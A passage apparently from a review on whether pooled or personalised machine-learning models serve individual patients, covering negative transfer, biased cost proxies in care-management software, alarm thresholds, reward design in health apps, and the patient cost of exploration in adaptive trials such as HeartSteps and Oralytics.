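| Everyone, weighted by similarity | 16.9 | 2,905 | 0.372 |
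| Yang and colleagues' method | 13.9 | 5,825 | 0.340 |

For loneliness, adding everyone else's data to a person's own raised the error from 18.8 to 21.8, an example of negative transfer. One likely reason is that people with similar sleep and heart rates use the rating scale differently. For meals, adding everyone else's data cut the error by a third. The 45 adults in that dataset had recorded only about ten days each, so a personal model had roughly five days of meals to learn from.

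Yang and colleagues' method gives more weight to similar people and uses dissimilar people as a contrast. It did best on loneliness and sleep but had more than twice the pooled model's error on meals. With a different kind of network, its meal error fell to 2,524, close to the best result. The published formula for the weights favours people whose data fit badly, but the text describes the opposite, so it is unclear which version produced the results. All these figures are averages, so they do not show how many people gained or lost.

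Dukre, Mohammad and colleagues (2026) found in *GlucoPRISM* that differences between glucose sensors, as well as between people's bodies, can cause negative transfer. They trained a model to keep information about the sensor separate from information about the wearer, then removed the sensor part before using the model on a new group of people. Across twelve such transfers, average AUC rose from 0.688 to 0.736, but the gain came from only four of them, and removing the sensor part made no difference in the other eight. A child's readings may look unusual only because she wears a different brand of sensor, in which case correcting for the sensor would help more than training a separate model for her.

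The benefit of pooling also depends on the amount of local data. In *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026) trained models on 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems. Training on all three gave only modest improvements over a model trained on a system's complete local data. The shared models' advantage shrank as more local data accumulated, as the theory of partial pooling predicts.

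A system that keeps learning can also suffer negative transfer over time. The survey *Federated Continual Learning* (2025) describes how a shared model can get worse at earlier tasks as it adapts to new ones, especially when its users' data differ.

### Choosing whose data to use

One way to avoid negative transfer is to check whether another person's data would push the model in the same direction as the patient's own. Campana, Salami and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, describe a method of this kind for wearable devices that exchange information when their wearers happen to meet. Every device starts with the same pooled model. The last part of the model, called the head, turns features of the sensor signal into a prediction. The method then works as follows:

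1. The device trains its model on its wearer's own data.
2. When other devices come within range, it gives each one a score based on how useful that device has been before, plus a bonus if it has rarely tried that device. It contacts the device with the highest score, or none if every score is below zero.
3. It sends a copy of its head to the chosen device. That device uses a small sample of its own wearer's data to calculate a gradient, which gives the change in the head's parameters that would reduce the error on that sample. It sends back the gradient and keeps the data.
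4. The original device calculates a gradient from its own wearer's data and compares the two. Their agreement, a, is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.
5. If a is zero or negative, the device ignores the other gradient. Otherwise it rescales that gradient to the same size as its own and mixes the two.
6. It updates its record of the other device's usefulness, U, to 0.8 × U + 0.2 × a.

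The weight on the other person's gradient in step 5 is

0.5 × U × a

if both U and a are positive, and zero otherwise. For example, if U is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the weight is 0.15, and the wearer's own data determine the other 85% of the change. The other person's weight can never exceed one half.

Campana and colleagues tested the selective method in simulations with data from nine people for activity recognition, and ten people each for fall detection and stress recognition. In activity recognition with frequent contacts over a simulated day, devices that learned only from their own wearer reached an accuracy of 0.68. Devices that averaged their models with those of everyone nearby reached 0.61, an instance of negative transfer. The selective method reached 0.82.

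Selection may not account for all of that gain, because the method also trains on the wearer's own data at each encounter. In a longer simulation based on about five days of real Bluetooth contacts, the selective method and devices that learned only from their wearer both reached 0.87. The two were also nearly equal throughout in fall detection. Other people's data therefore helped most before a device had trained much on its wearer, and selection mainly kept that data from doing harm.

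A method that accepts only gradients that agree with the wearer's own data could also reject useful information. If a wearer has never fallen, their data contain no falls, so a gradient from someone who has fallen may conflict with those data, and the device would then discard an example it needs. Peretti and colleagues found a similar problem when fine-tuning made their models worse at recognising activities missing from the fine-tuning data.

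### Too little personal data

Overfitting is the opposite failure to negative transfer. A model overfits when it learns accidental details of a small dataset as if they were lasting patterns. Nicolaou and colleagues tested networks with between 98,000 and 2 million parameters. In one of their datasets, each person had only about 22 hourly observations, and fine-tuning made the longer forecasts up to 40% worse. They suggest collecting at least one or two weeks of data before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can hurt even with more data. In the dataset with about 84 days per person, it raised one network's error in next-day sleep forecasts by 31%.

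A model can show how uncertain its estimate is by also giving a range. *Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation* built a separate model of this kind for each of 87 people. For the ranges to contain the person's true pain level 95% of the time, they had to cover 78% of the pain scale on average, which is too wide to be of much use. The pooled model's ranges were narrower because it had more data.

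How quickly a patient accumulates useful data depends on where the labels (records of what happened) come from. A glucose monitor labels its own forecasts by later measuring the glucose level it predicted. A seizure detector needs someone to confirm that a seizure occurred. The method in *Personalization on a Budget* (2025) needs about six and a half minutes of labelled recording a day and updates the model about six times a day. In *An Implantable Device that Converses with Patients and Learns to Co-Manage Epilepsy*, patients supply labels by pressing a button or answering alerts on a phone. But patients can miss their own seizures, particularly during sleep, and a personal model would then learn from wrong labels.

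### New patients

A new patient has no data for fine-tuning and therefore depends on the pooled model, however badly it fits.

Pooled models can perform very poorly on individuals they were not trained on. *Interpretable Multimodal EEG-ECG Framework for Neonatal Seizure Prediction and Patient-Adaptive Transfer Learning* (2025) reports that a model predicted seizures with 58% accuracy in newborns outside its training data. After fine-tuning on five minutes of labelled recordings per class from the same baby, accuracy rose to 96%. Some of that rise may reflect the similarity between recordings made close together. Fine-tuning also requires the baby to have already had a seizure, so the improved model cannot predict the first one.

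Pooled models can work better for new users when people are more alike. In *Digital biomarkers for interstitial glucose prediction in healthy individuals*, a pooled model predicted glucose in five additional participants with an error of about 18 mg/dL, without using food diaries. Healthy people's glucose stays within a fairly narrow range, so it is easier to predict than glucose in people with diabetes.

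An average is also a poor guide to how well forecasts will work for a new patient. *Epileptic seizure forecasting with wearable‐based nocturnal sleep features* cites a study by Meisel and colleagues in which forecasts beat chance for 30 of 69 patients. Someone using the device for the first time has no way to know whether its forecasts will beat chance for them.

Even after years with a monitor, a patient may have no record of severe low blood sugar or a dangerous heart rhythm. This is a reason to keep a pooled model running alongside a personal one, as Peretti and colleagues suggest for unusual activities.

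### Accuracy and health

A more accurate forecast improves a patient's health only if it leads to a better decision. Zhang, Que and Wang (2026), in *PMB-NN*, show how a model can forecast accurately and still be a poor guide to decisions. They trained personal glucose models for 25 adults with type 1 diabetes, using six to eight weeks of records from automated insulin pumps. The typical error was about 16 mg/dL for forecasts 30 minutes ahead. They then added insulin to the input at times when glucose was high, to see whether the forecast would fall or stay the same, as it should. It did so in 85% of cases for the median participant. In the rest, the model predicted that more insulin would raise glucose.

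The likely cause is the training data. An automated pump may give more insulin when glucose is already rising, so insulin and rising glucose appear together in the records, and a model can learn that link without learning that insulin lowers glucose. Training on a patient's own data does not remove this problem, because the patient's pump creates the same pattern. A model with this flaw could still give useful warnings, but it would be unsafe for choosing insulin doses.

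None of the studies above randomly assigned patients to a pooled or a personal model and then compared their health, and it is unclear whether any trial has. The existing comparisons support claims about prediction errors and false alarms, but any benefit to patients from personal learning can only be inferred from them.

Insulin pumps that adjust to their wearer are an obvious place to test whether pooled models serve individuals worse. A trial that compares such a pump with the patient's usual treatment can show whether the whole device helps, but it cannot show how much of any benefit is due to personal learning rather than automatic dosing. To measure the effect of personal learning, both groups would need the same pump, with that feature switched on in only one. Researchers could then compare the time spent in a safe glucose range and the number of severe lows.

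Even that design would give only the average effect. Finding out which patients are worse off would require each patient to use both versions, ideally several times in random order, because illness, holidays or chance could easily explain a single good or bad month.

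## What happens when the system is rewarded for something other than the patient's health?

Pooling can make a model less accurate for some patients, but even a perfectly accurate model can fail patients if it predicts the wrong thing. Developers need an outcome already recorded for thousands of people, and health itself is hard to record. They often train on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one they want. Common proxies are the cost of a patient's care, hospital admissions, and how often someone opens an app. The organisation that pays for the system may also care about the proxy for its own sake, as an insurer does about cost.

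*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* uses the term "label bias" for training a model on a biased proxy instead of the ideal target. Models built for a single patient can have this problem too, since a model that predicts a patient's medical bills perfectly may still be a poor guide to how ill that patient is.

### Cost as a stand-in for illness

The best-known example comes from American "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help from dedicated nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to offer them to. By industry estimates, such software scores about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used product, which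 ICD10monitor's *A Tyranny of Algorithms* identifies as Optum's Impact Pro. They had access to its inputs, scores and training target, which is unusual for outside researchers.

The study covered primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used each patient's insurance claims from one year to produce a risk score for the next. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

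At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. To estimate how this affected access to the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to swap were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7% to 46.5%.

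The software did not use race as an input. The gap came from the target, a patient's total medical spending in the coming year. The software predicted spending about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. The software correctly predicted lower spending on these patients, and the hospital treated their lower scores as a sign of better health.

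Collecting more records would not have helped, because the new records would have contained the same gap between illness and spending.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method but a different target for each. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Training target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
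|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Compared with the cost model, the model trained on chronic conditions selected patients who accounted for about a quarter less spending and 40% more illness. The share of Black patients nearly doubled but was still well below the 46.5% in the swap. One likely reason is that the swap used the illnesses patients actually had that year, while a model has to predict them from the previous year's claims.

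The hospital's doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance, while choosing those with the most predicted illnesses at each score would have produced 26.9%. A doctor who believes that the score measures medical need has little reason to look for this kind of error.

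After Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated their analysis on its own data from 3.7 million insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they changed only the model's label, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

Even a count of illnesses is a proxy, though. The ideal target would be how much the programme would help each patient. Health systems assume that the sickest patients gain most, but an extra nurse may do little for someone with advanced disease, and a less ill person who keeps missing appointments may gain more from a little help. To estimate the gain, researchers have to compare similar patients with and without the programme.

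### Cost targets since 2019

The records in that study are more than ten years old, but hospitals still use predicted cost to choose patients. In December 2024, UCLA Health in Los Angeles began using a cost model to select patients on Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the federal insurance programme for older people, and it is testing the approach in a randomised trial. According to MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients*, each month the model identifies the 500 patients with the highest predicted costs. Staff contact a random half of them, and the rest wait ten months unless their clinician asks for an earlier place.

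The main outcome in the trial's analysis plan (2025) is the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital, with spending as a secondary outcome. UCLA therefore selects patients by cost but judges the programme mainly by health. The trial can show whether patients with high predicted costs benefit, but not whether patients with lower predicted costs would have benefited more, because it leaves them out. Tundra Space's *AI-Supported Care Engagement for Next-step Delivery* describes a trial at Intermountain Health in Utah that aims to find out whether an AI-supported care programme changes what the insurer spends over 12 months. A programme could do well on that measure without improving anyone's health.

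Predicting cost more accurately can make the problem worse. *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare* describes Franklin, a model that predicted spending much better than Medicare's standard formula. Franklin placed 15.8% of Black and 22.9% of Hispanic beneficiaries in the lowest tenth of predicted spending, compared with 10.1% and 12.2% under the standard formula. Franklin's percentages closely matched those for actual spending. Cost is a reasonable target for risk adjustment, which sets payments to insurers. But if a hospital used such a model to decide who needs extra care, patients who already receive too little care for their illnesses would rank even lower.

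Retraining can add errors of its own. Medicare's formula weights each diagnosis based on what patients with that diagnosis cost, and officials periodically update the weights using recent spending. Penn LDI's *When a Resolved Billing Scandal Becomes Embedded in New Payment Policy* explains that the update proposed for 2027 uses data from 2024, when spending on skin substitutes (products for covering wounds) spiked. The spike raises the weights of the conditions involved and lowers the others in relative terms. An adaptive system that retrained on cost every month would pick up such a distortion much sooner, even if patients' health had not changed.

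Using diagnoses instead of cost also has limits, because a doctor must first have found the illness. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* warns that if doctors underdiagnose people from minority groups, a model based on diagnoses will underestimate their spending. *Redesigning Medicaid frailty algorithms* finds that the rules American states use to identify medically frail adults miss most adults with functional disabilities, and that the gaps are larger for Black, rural, and American Indian and Alaska Native people.

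A health system can check a proxy before using it. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* recommends asking what the proxy measures and for whom, then comparing it with clinical records separately for each group. In the 2019 case, this would have revealed the problem before any patient lost a place. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, were enough to compare total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions as proxies and find the least biased.

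### One alarm threshold for everyone

Even when a model predicts the right event, its alarm threshold can be set to serve a population-level goal. The following example uses invented numbers.

Suppose 1,000 children wear glucose monitors, and every evening the software forecasts each child's risk of a severe low overnight. On a typical night, 40 children have a risk of 50%, 160 have a risk of 10%, and 800 have a risk of 1%. If the forecasts are accurate, these groups will have about 20, 16 and 8 lows, or 44 in total. The developer doesn't want families to switch the alarm off, so it allows at most 60 false alarms a night across all users.

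With a single threshold, the developer can warn only the families of the 40 children at 50%. This catches 20 lows and causes 20 false alarms. Warning the 10% group too would catch another 16 lows but add 144 false alarms, far more than the limit allows. The other 24 lows therefore happen without a warning.

Suppose two children each have about three lows in a 30-night month. One has a 50% risk on six nights and almost none on the others. Her parents get six alarms, about three of them real. The other child's lows are harder to predict. She has a 10% risk every night, and her parents never get an alarm. New users and children with unusual glucose patterns are likely to be like the second child, because the model has less information about them.

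A personal threshold would start from how many false alarms a family would accept for each low it catches. Call this number k. At a risk of p, there are (1 − p)/p false alarms for every real one, so the family should get a warning whenever

p ≥ 1/(1 + k)

A family that would accept 5 false alarms per low has a threshold of about 17%. One that would accept 15, perhaps because their child sleeps through lows, has a threshold of about 6%. Suppose the families of 40 of the 160 children at 10% would accept 15, and all other families would accept 5.

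| Rule | Lows with a warning | Lows without a warning | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn everyone at 20% or above | 20 | 24 | 20 |
| Warn everyone at 10% or above | 36 | 8 | 164 |
| Use each family's own threshold | 24 | 20 | 56 |

Personal thresholds catch four more lows than the 20% rule and stay within the developer's limit. All the extra false alarms go to families who would rather have them than miss a low.

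But they don't make the forecasts better. A child whose risk is 10% every night would now set off an alarm every night, and about 27 of every 30 alarms would be false. Her parents would learn nothing from an alarm that always sounds. They would be better off with a routine check during the night, or a change in her insulin that lowers the risk.

### Rewarding app use

Some health apps both make predictions and choose actions. They use reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a number called a reward after each action and adjusts its later choices to collect as much reward as possible. Developers have to decide what earns the reward.

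*Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) describes LowSalt4Life 2, a trial for people with high blood pressure. When participants in one part of the trial arrive at a grocery store or restaurant, an algorithm decides whether to send a notification from the study's app, where they can look up lower-salt options. The reward is 1 if the participant opens the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

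Gonzalez and colleagues stress that the reward is different from the behaviour that matters, which is choosing food with less salt. They would have preferred to reward the choice itself, but a phone cannot detect it, and laboratory tests of salt intake cannot measure a decision made a few minutes earlier. Asking participants each time would have burdened them, and their answers would often have been missing or wrong.

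The proxy can fail in either direction. Someone can open the app and then order a salty meal, which still earns a reward of 1. Someone else may have learned which foods to choose and eat well without opening the app, which earns no reward. Gonzalez and colleagues expect the second problem towards the end of the study, when the algorithm may send too few reminders to people who would still find them useful. They accepted this because people also get tired of notifications.

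The trial mainly compares salt intake with and without the notifications, so the researchers can find out whether the notifications achieve their purpose. A commercial app that records only how much people use it has no such check. Gonzalez and colleagues also lacked this check when they compared their algorithm with two alternatives in simulations, because they scored each algorithm by how likely users were to open the app.

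Delayed effects are another difficulty. The trial uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that picks the action with the best expected immediate reward in the current situation. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a notification raises the chance of opening the app by 10 percentage points now, but irritates the user enough to lower it by 1.5 points on each of the next ten shopping trips. The total effect is

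0.10 − (10 × 0.015) = −0.05

A contextual bandit takes account of only the first term, so it sends the notification. One remedy is to subtract a penalty for each notification:

reward = (1 if the user opens the app, otherwise 0) − c × (1 if the app sent a notification, otherwise 0)

With c = 0.15, the algorithm sends a notification only if it expects an immediate gain of more than 15 points, so it would not send this one. Gonzalez and colleagues leave such a penalty to future work. Other methods estimate long-term effects directly, but they usually need a lot of data, and the researchers expected each participant to make only two to four relevant trips a week.

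If c is the same for everyone, it causes the same problem as a single alarm threshold. With a penalty set for the average user, the system sends too few reminders to a forgetful person who would welcome more, and too many to someone who dislikes them.

### Letting users set the goal

Users could instead define the reward themselves. Mandyam, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Interventions with User-Defined Goals for Health Behavior Change*, object that earlier algorithms maximised an outcome that researchers had chosen, such as the number of steps, as if more were always better for everyone. Their algorithm uses everyone's data to predict outcomes but gives each user a separate reward:

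reward = w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂ + …

Each U measures how well an action meets one of the user's goals or preferences, such as walking 10,000 steps or getting few notifications. The weights add up to 1 and reflect how much each goal matters.

For every decision, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a plausible set of parameters for the shared model, given the data so far. Drawing them at random means that it sometimes tries an action whose effect is uncertain.
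2. It predicts what each possible action would do to the user's step count.
3. It converts each prediction into that user's reward and picks the action with the highest.
4. It observes the actual step count and updates the shared model.

Mandyam and colleagues' algorithm can learn from the combined data of users with different goals, such as walking 6,000 steps or 12,000. They prove an upper limit on its regret, which is the total reward it loses compared with always choosing the best action. The limit grows at nearly the same rate as that of a standard algorithm with one shared goal, but it is multiplied by a constant that depends on how sharply a user's reward changes with the outcome.

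The algorithm was tested only in simulations. In one, constant notifications produced more steps than notifications sent only when users were below their goal, but earned less reward because users found them a burden. With 40 simulated users, the new algorithm had lower regret than one that maximised steps and one that learned from each user separately. The comparison with the step-maximising algorithm was somewhat one-sided, because both were scored on the reward that only the new algorithm was trying to increase.

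The other simulation combined the preferences of 209 survey respondents with attendance records from a study of more than 60,000 gym members. The new algorithm chose incentives and messages that people liked better, but it produced about as many gym visits as an algorithm that maximised visits or one that chose at random. This is evidence that user-defined rewards can respect people's preferences, but not that they make people exercise more. Mandyam and colleagues suspect that people would respond better to messages they like. Their simulation could not test this, because the preferences and the gym visits came from different people.

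The method also requires users to express their goals as numbers, which is hard for someone who just wants to feel healthier. The developer keeps a good deal of control, too. In one version of the gym simulation, the weight on users' preferences shrank over the four weeks until only gym visits counted. That may be sensible if early trust keeps people using the app, but the system gradually stops optimizing for the goal the user chose.

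### When a population aim is justified

Some systems have to rank patients whatever their training target. UCLA's nurses contact about 250 patients a month out of some 480,000. *On the Impact of Predictive Analytics-Driven Disease Management Interventions* describes a heart failure programme in which the number of available nurses determined how many patients received a call. A doctor can argue for one patient's place, but if that patient gets it, another has to wait. When places are this limited, it is reasonable to look for the ranking that does the most good overall.

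The 2019 findings are consistent with this. Using cost as the label meant that healthier people got places while sicker people went without, which harmed the population's health as well as the individuals who missed out. A better label would make better use of the same places, though most patients would still not get one.

There is also some evidence that ranking patients helps. *Proactive Care Management of AI-Identified At-Risk Patients Decreases Preventable Admissions* (2024) covers 48 UCLA clinics that began, at different times, offering extra care to patients chosen by an earlier AI model. The programme reduced potentially preventable hospital admissions on average, but this result doesn't show which patients benefited.

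Limiting total alarms has a similar justification on a hospital ward, where the same nurses answer every alarm. People who hear many false alarms start to respond late or not at all, which is known as alert fatigue. Suppose the 44 lows in the alarm example happened on wards in a large hospital group. The 20% rule produces 40 alarms a night, and if nurses respond promptly to 90% of them, they reach 18 patients in time. The 10% rule produces 200 alarms, and nurses would have to respond promptly to half of them to reach the same 18 patients. If they managed only 40%, they would reach about 14, so the more sensitive alarm would leave patients worse off on average. A patient who asked for a lower threshold on such a ward would also use time that nurses could spend on others.

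This argument is much weaker at home. A false alarm in one child's bedroom doesn't wake another child's parents, so each family can choose its own threshold without disturbing the others. A developer may still prefer a single threshold because it is easier to test and explain, but must weigh that convenience against the lows it misses. The argument is stronger if the alarms also go to a clinic, because one family's false alarms then take up time that the care team could give to other children.

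## Does learning by experiment cost the patients it learns from?

A glucose alarm can learn from readings it collects anyway, but a system that chooses actions learns only about the actions it tries. If a toothbrushing app sends a reminder every morning, its records contain no mornings without one, so nobody can use them to tell whether the reminder helps. To find out, the app has to skip some reminders, including some that would probably have worked.

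Researchers call it exploration when a system chooses an action partly to learn its effect, even though another action currently looks better for the patient. An app that explores too little can keep using a worse action indefinitely. Suppose prompt A gets a user to brush their teeth properly 60% of the time and prompt B 50% of the time. If the app tries each prompt 20 times and then keeps whichever has done better, B will be ahead by chance about one time in five, and the user will get the worse prompt from then on.

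The usual measure of what a patient loses is regret, as in Mandyam and colleagues' work on user-defined goals:

regret = sum over all decisions of (success rate of the best action − success rate of the action chosen)

Each use of B adds 0.1 to the regret, whether or not the user brushes that time. In a simulation, researchers can calculate regret exactly because they decided in advance which action is best. With real patients, nobody knows the best action, so nobody can check the regret, as Ghosh, Kim and colleagues point out in *Did we personalize?* (2023). The evidence on how much benefit real patients lose through exploration is therefore indirect.

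### Thompson sampling, one decision at a time

Most of the trials described below use a method called Thompson sampling. At each decision, the app estimates the probability that a prompt would be better than no prompt, and sends one with that probability. One example is HeartSteps, a phone app that suggests short bouts of activity to people with mildly raised blood pressure. Liao, Greenewald and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized HeartSteps*, describe its algorithm, which in simplified form works as follows:

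1. The researchers start with an estimate of how much a suggestion helps, and of how uncertain that estimate is, based on an earlier study.
2. When a decision is due, the app reads the user's situation, such as their location and how many suggestions they have had lately.
3. It calculates the probability that a suggestion would help in that situation.
4. If the probability lies outside preset limits, the app replaces it with the nearest limit.
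5. It makes a random draw with that probability, and either sends the suggestion or does nothing.
6. It counts the user's steps over the next 30 minutes.
7. Overnight, it uses the day's results to update the estimate and its uncertainty.

Suppose the app estimates that a suggestion raises the chance of a walk by 5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 10 points. On a bell curve, that gives a 69% probability that the true effect is above zero, so the app sends the suggestion 69% of the time. If more data leave the estimate at 5 points but shrink the standard deviation to 2.5, the probability rises to 98%, and the app explores less.

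As in LowSalt4Life 2, too many messages can make later ones less effective, so HeartSteps keeps a running count of recent suggestions. It subtracts 5% from the count at each decision and adds 1 for each new suggestion. The algorithm uses this count to estimate how much another suggestion would reduce later activity, and the suggestion's immediate effect has to exceed that loss. If the estimated loss is 3 points, the 69% in the example falls to 58%.

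### Why the odds never reach zero or one

The limits in step 4 stop exploration from fading completely. Liao and colleagues kept the chance of a suggestion between 10% and 80%. (Ghosh and colleagues, who analysed the later trial, give the limits as 20% and 80%.) The limits are meant to keep the system learning in case a user's response changes, and to let researchers estimate the effect of the suggestions after the trial.

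The odds of sending a prompt differ from one decision to the next, so simply comparing outcomes with and without a prompt would be misleading. One standard correction divides each outcome by the probability of the action that led to it. An outcome counts five times if the action had a 20% chance of being chosen. At a 1% chance it counts 100 times, so one lucky success can swing the result. An action that had no chance of being chosen has no outcomes to count.

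Keeping the worse action in play has a price. Suppose the app already has strong evidence that A is better than B, but must keep using B 20% of the time. The expected loss per decision is

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.02 successes

Over 140 decisions, or two a day for ten weeks, this comes to 2.8 fewer proper brushings, or about 81 instead of 84. The table compares this minimum with two others. The last three columns give the standard error in percentage points, which is the typical size of the error in the estimated gap between A and B. The true gap is 10 points.

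| Minimum share for B | Successes lost per user | Error with 1 user's data | Error with 10 users' data | Error with 72 users' data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7 | 19.4 | 6.1 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 2.8 | 10.5 | 3.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 7.0 | 8.4 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

With a 20% minimum, one user's data give an error about as large as the gap between the prompts, so they are little help in telling which prompt is better, even for that user. Data from 72 users are easily enough to tell, but by then those users have lost about 200 successes in total. Most of the benefit goes to people who use the app later.

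The table also suggests that a 20% minimum is more than researchers need if they only want the average effect. A 5% minimum gives an error of 2.3 points with a quarter of the loss to patients. The higher minimum is easier to defend when researchers also want to know whether the effect differs between groups, such as mornings and evenings or younger and older users, because each of those comparisons uses only part of the data.

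But exploration sometimes benefits the user. If an unusual user responds better to B, the 20% minimum gives that user more successes than A alone would, and may allow the app to detect the difference. People's responses also change over time. In the first HeartSteps study, the suggestions became less effective the longer people took part, so an app that stopped testing them after a good first fortnight would have kept sending them based on outdated evidence.

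A fixed minimum suits a trial better than a permanent product, because the user keeps bearing the loss after the researchers have their answer. The minimum keeps the expected loss per decision from falling below 0.02, whereas without it the loss would shrink towards zero as the app learns. Over ten years of twice-daily decisions, the user would lose about 146 successes.

### HeartSteps and the user who did not respond

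The first HeartSteps study lasted 42 days and involved 37 inactive but healthy adults. Five times a day, the app had a fixed 30% chance of sending a suggestion. Liao and colleagues used the results to set the starting estimates for a 90-day trial with Thompson sampling. Each participant in that trial had a separate model, which started from those estimates and then learned only from that person's data.

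The algorithm was first tested in simulations of the 37 earlier participants, against a standard version of Thompson sampling that ignored the later effects of sending too many suggestions. It earned more total reward than the standard version for 29 of the participants, but not for the other eight.

Results from the first eight people in the new trial looked encouraging. On average, they took 125 more steps in the half hour after each decision than in their first week, when they wore a fitness tracker but had no app. Seven of the eight improved. But there was no comparison group, and the novelty of the app or better weather could also have made them walk more.

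The eighth person took 38 fewer steps per half hour. The model's estimate of the effect of suggestions on this user started above zero then fell below it, but the chance of sending one stayed between 20% and 40%. With five decisions a day, that is one or two suggestions daily for someone they did not seem to help, which Liao and colleagues concluded was probably too many. Another participant responded well at first but began to tire of the suggestions, and the algorithm took about six days to start sending fewer. The team was revising the algorithm in response to both cases.

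In both cases the algorithm adapted slowly. Random choices produce patterns by chance, which can make it hard to tell whether the algorithm has adapted to a user at all. Ghosh and colleagues examined this with data from the trial's 91 participants. For each person, they calculated how often the model predicted that a suggestion would help. A rate near 50% suggests that the model learned nothing consistent, while a rate above 90% or below 10% looks like personalisation. Of the 63 people with enough reliable data, 18 had rates above 90% or below 10%.

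The researchers then simulated the trial 500 times with the same algorithm, but with suggestions that had no effect on anyone. About 20% of these simulations produced a more extreme count than 18, so the number of people showing apparent personalisation could easily be due to chance. For 17 of the 18 people, the model nearly always predicted that a suggestion would help, and no simulation produced that many. It nearly always predicted the opposite for only one person, and every simulation produced more than one such person. Taken individually, 13 of the 18 patterns were unlikely to be due to chance.

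HeartSteps therefore seems to have learned that suggestions worked for some people. There is little sign that it learned to leave others alone, as the eighth pilot user needed, perhaps because few such people took part. The model also seems to have learned that suggestions worked better at times of day when a person's activity was regular, and that their effect depended on whether the person was at home or work. The team had expected app use to matter too, but the differences linked to it were no greater than chance would produce. These tests examined the model's predictions and do not show that personalisation made anyone walk more.

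### When early users pay for later ones

With a personal model, the patient who is experimented on at least benefits from what the model learns. Oralytics, an app that encourages people at risk of dental disease to brush well, used one pooled model for everybody. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang et al., 2024) describes the trial, which ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 patients from dental clinics in Los Angeles. Each patient received an electric toothbrush with sensors. Twice a day for 70 days, the app used Thompson sampling to choose whether to send the patient a prompt, and every Sunday the software updated the model with everyone's data. The reward was brushing quality, minus a penalty for prompts likely to wear the user out.

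The researchers expected participants to respond differently from one another, but judged that 140 decisions per person were too few to support separate models, so they pooled everyone's data. Pooling changes who benefits from exploration. About five people joined every two weeks over about 20 weeks, and each stayed for ten. The first participants had left before the last arrived, so the experiments on them improved a model they no longer used. The last participants got prompts based on months of other participants' data.

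Everyone in the Oralytics trial got the app, according to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (2024), so the trial cannot show whether people brushed better than they would have without it. The app sent prompts at random with known probabilities, so researchers can still test whether a prompt improved the next brushing session. Trella and colleagues planned a second phase, a randomised controlled trial, to start in spring 2025.

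IntelligentPooling is a compromise between the two approaches. It partially pools users' responses, and pools less when users seem to differ more. In *Rapidly Personalizing Mobile Health Treatment Policies with Limited Data*, Tomkins, Liao and colleagues (2020) report that its regret was 26% lower on average than that of a leading alternative, Gang of Bandits, in simulations based on an earlier activity study. Each simulated trial had 32 users who stayed for ten weeks, and the researchers ran 50 trials for each of three populations: one in which everyone responded alike, one with two distinct groups, and one in which people varied gradually. Gang of Bandits needs information about which users resemble each other. The researchers deliberately made this information imperfect, as it would be in practice, but better information would probably have narrowed the gap.

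The population with two groups shows what an average regret can hide. For one group, sending an activity suggestion was the right choice only 25% of the time. IntelligentPooling sent one 36% of the time, compared with 46% for a fully pooled model and 49% for separate personal models. The algorithms had to keep the chance of sending between 10% and 80%. Even with perfect knowledge, an algorithm within those limits would have sent a suggestion

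0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 27.5%

of the time. The limits therefore account for only a small part of the excess, and most of it comes from slow learning. Personal models did worst for this group because each had so little data.

Tomkins and colleagues also used IntelligentPooling with ten real users, starting with data from ten earlier ones. As each person's data accumulated, their probability of being sent a suggestion tended to move further from the one a fully pooled model would have set. This is weak evidence of personalisation, because a trend among only ten people could be due to chance. They did not measure regret in this pilot.

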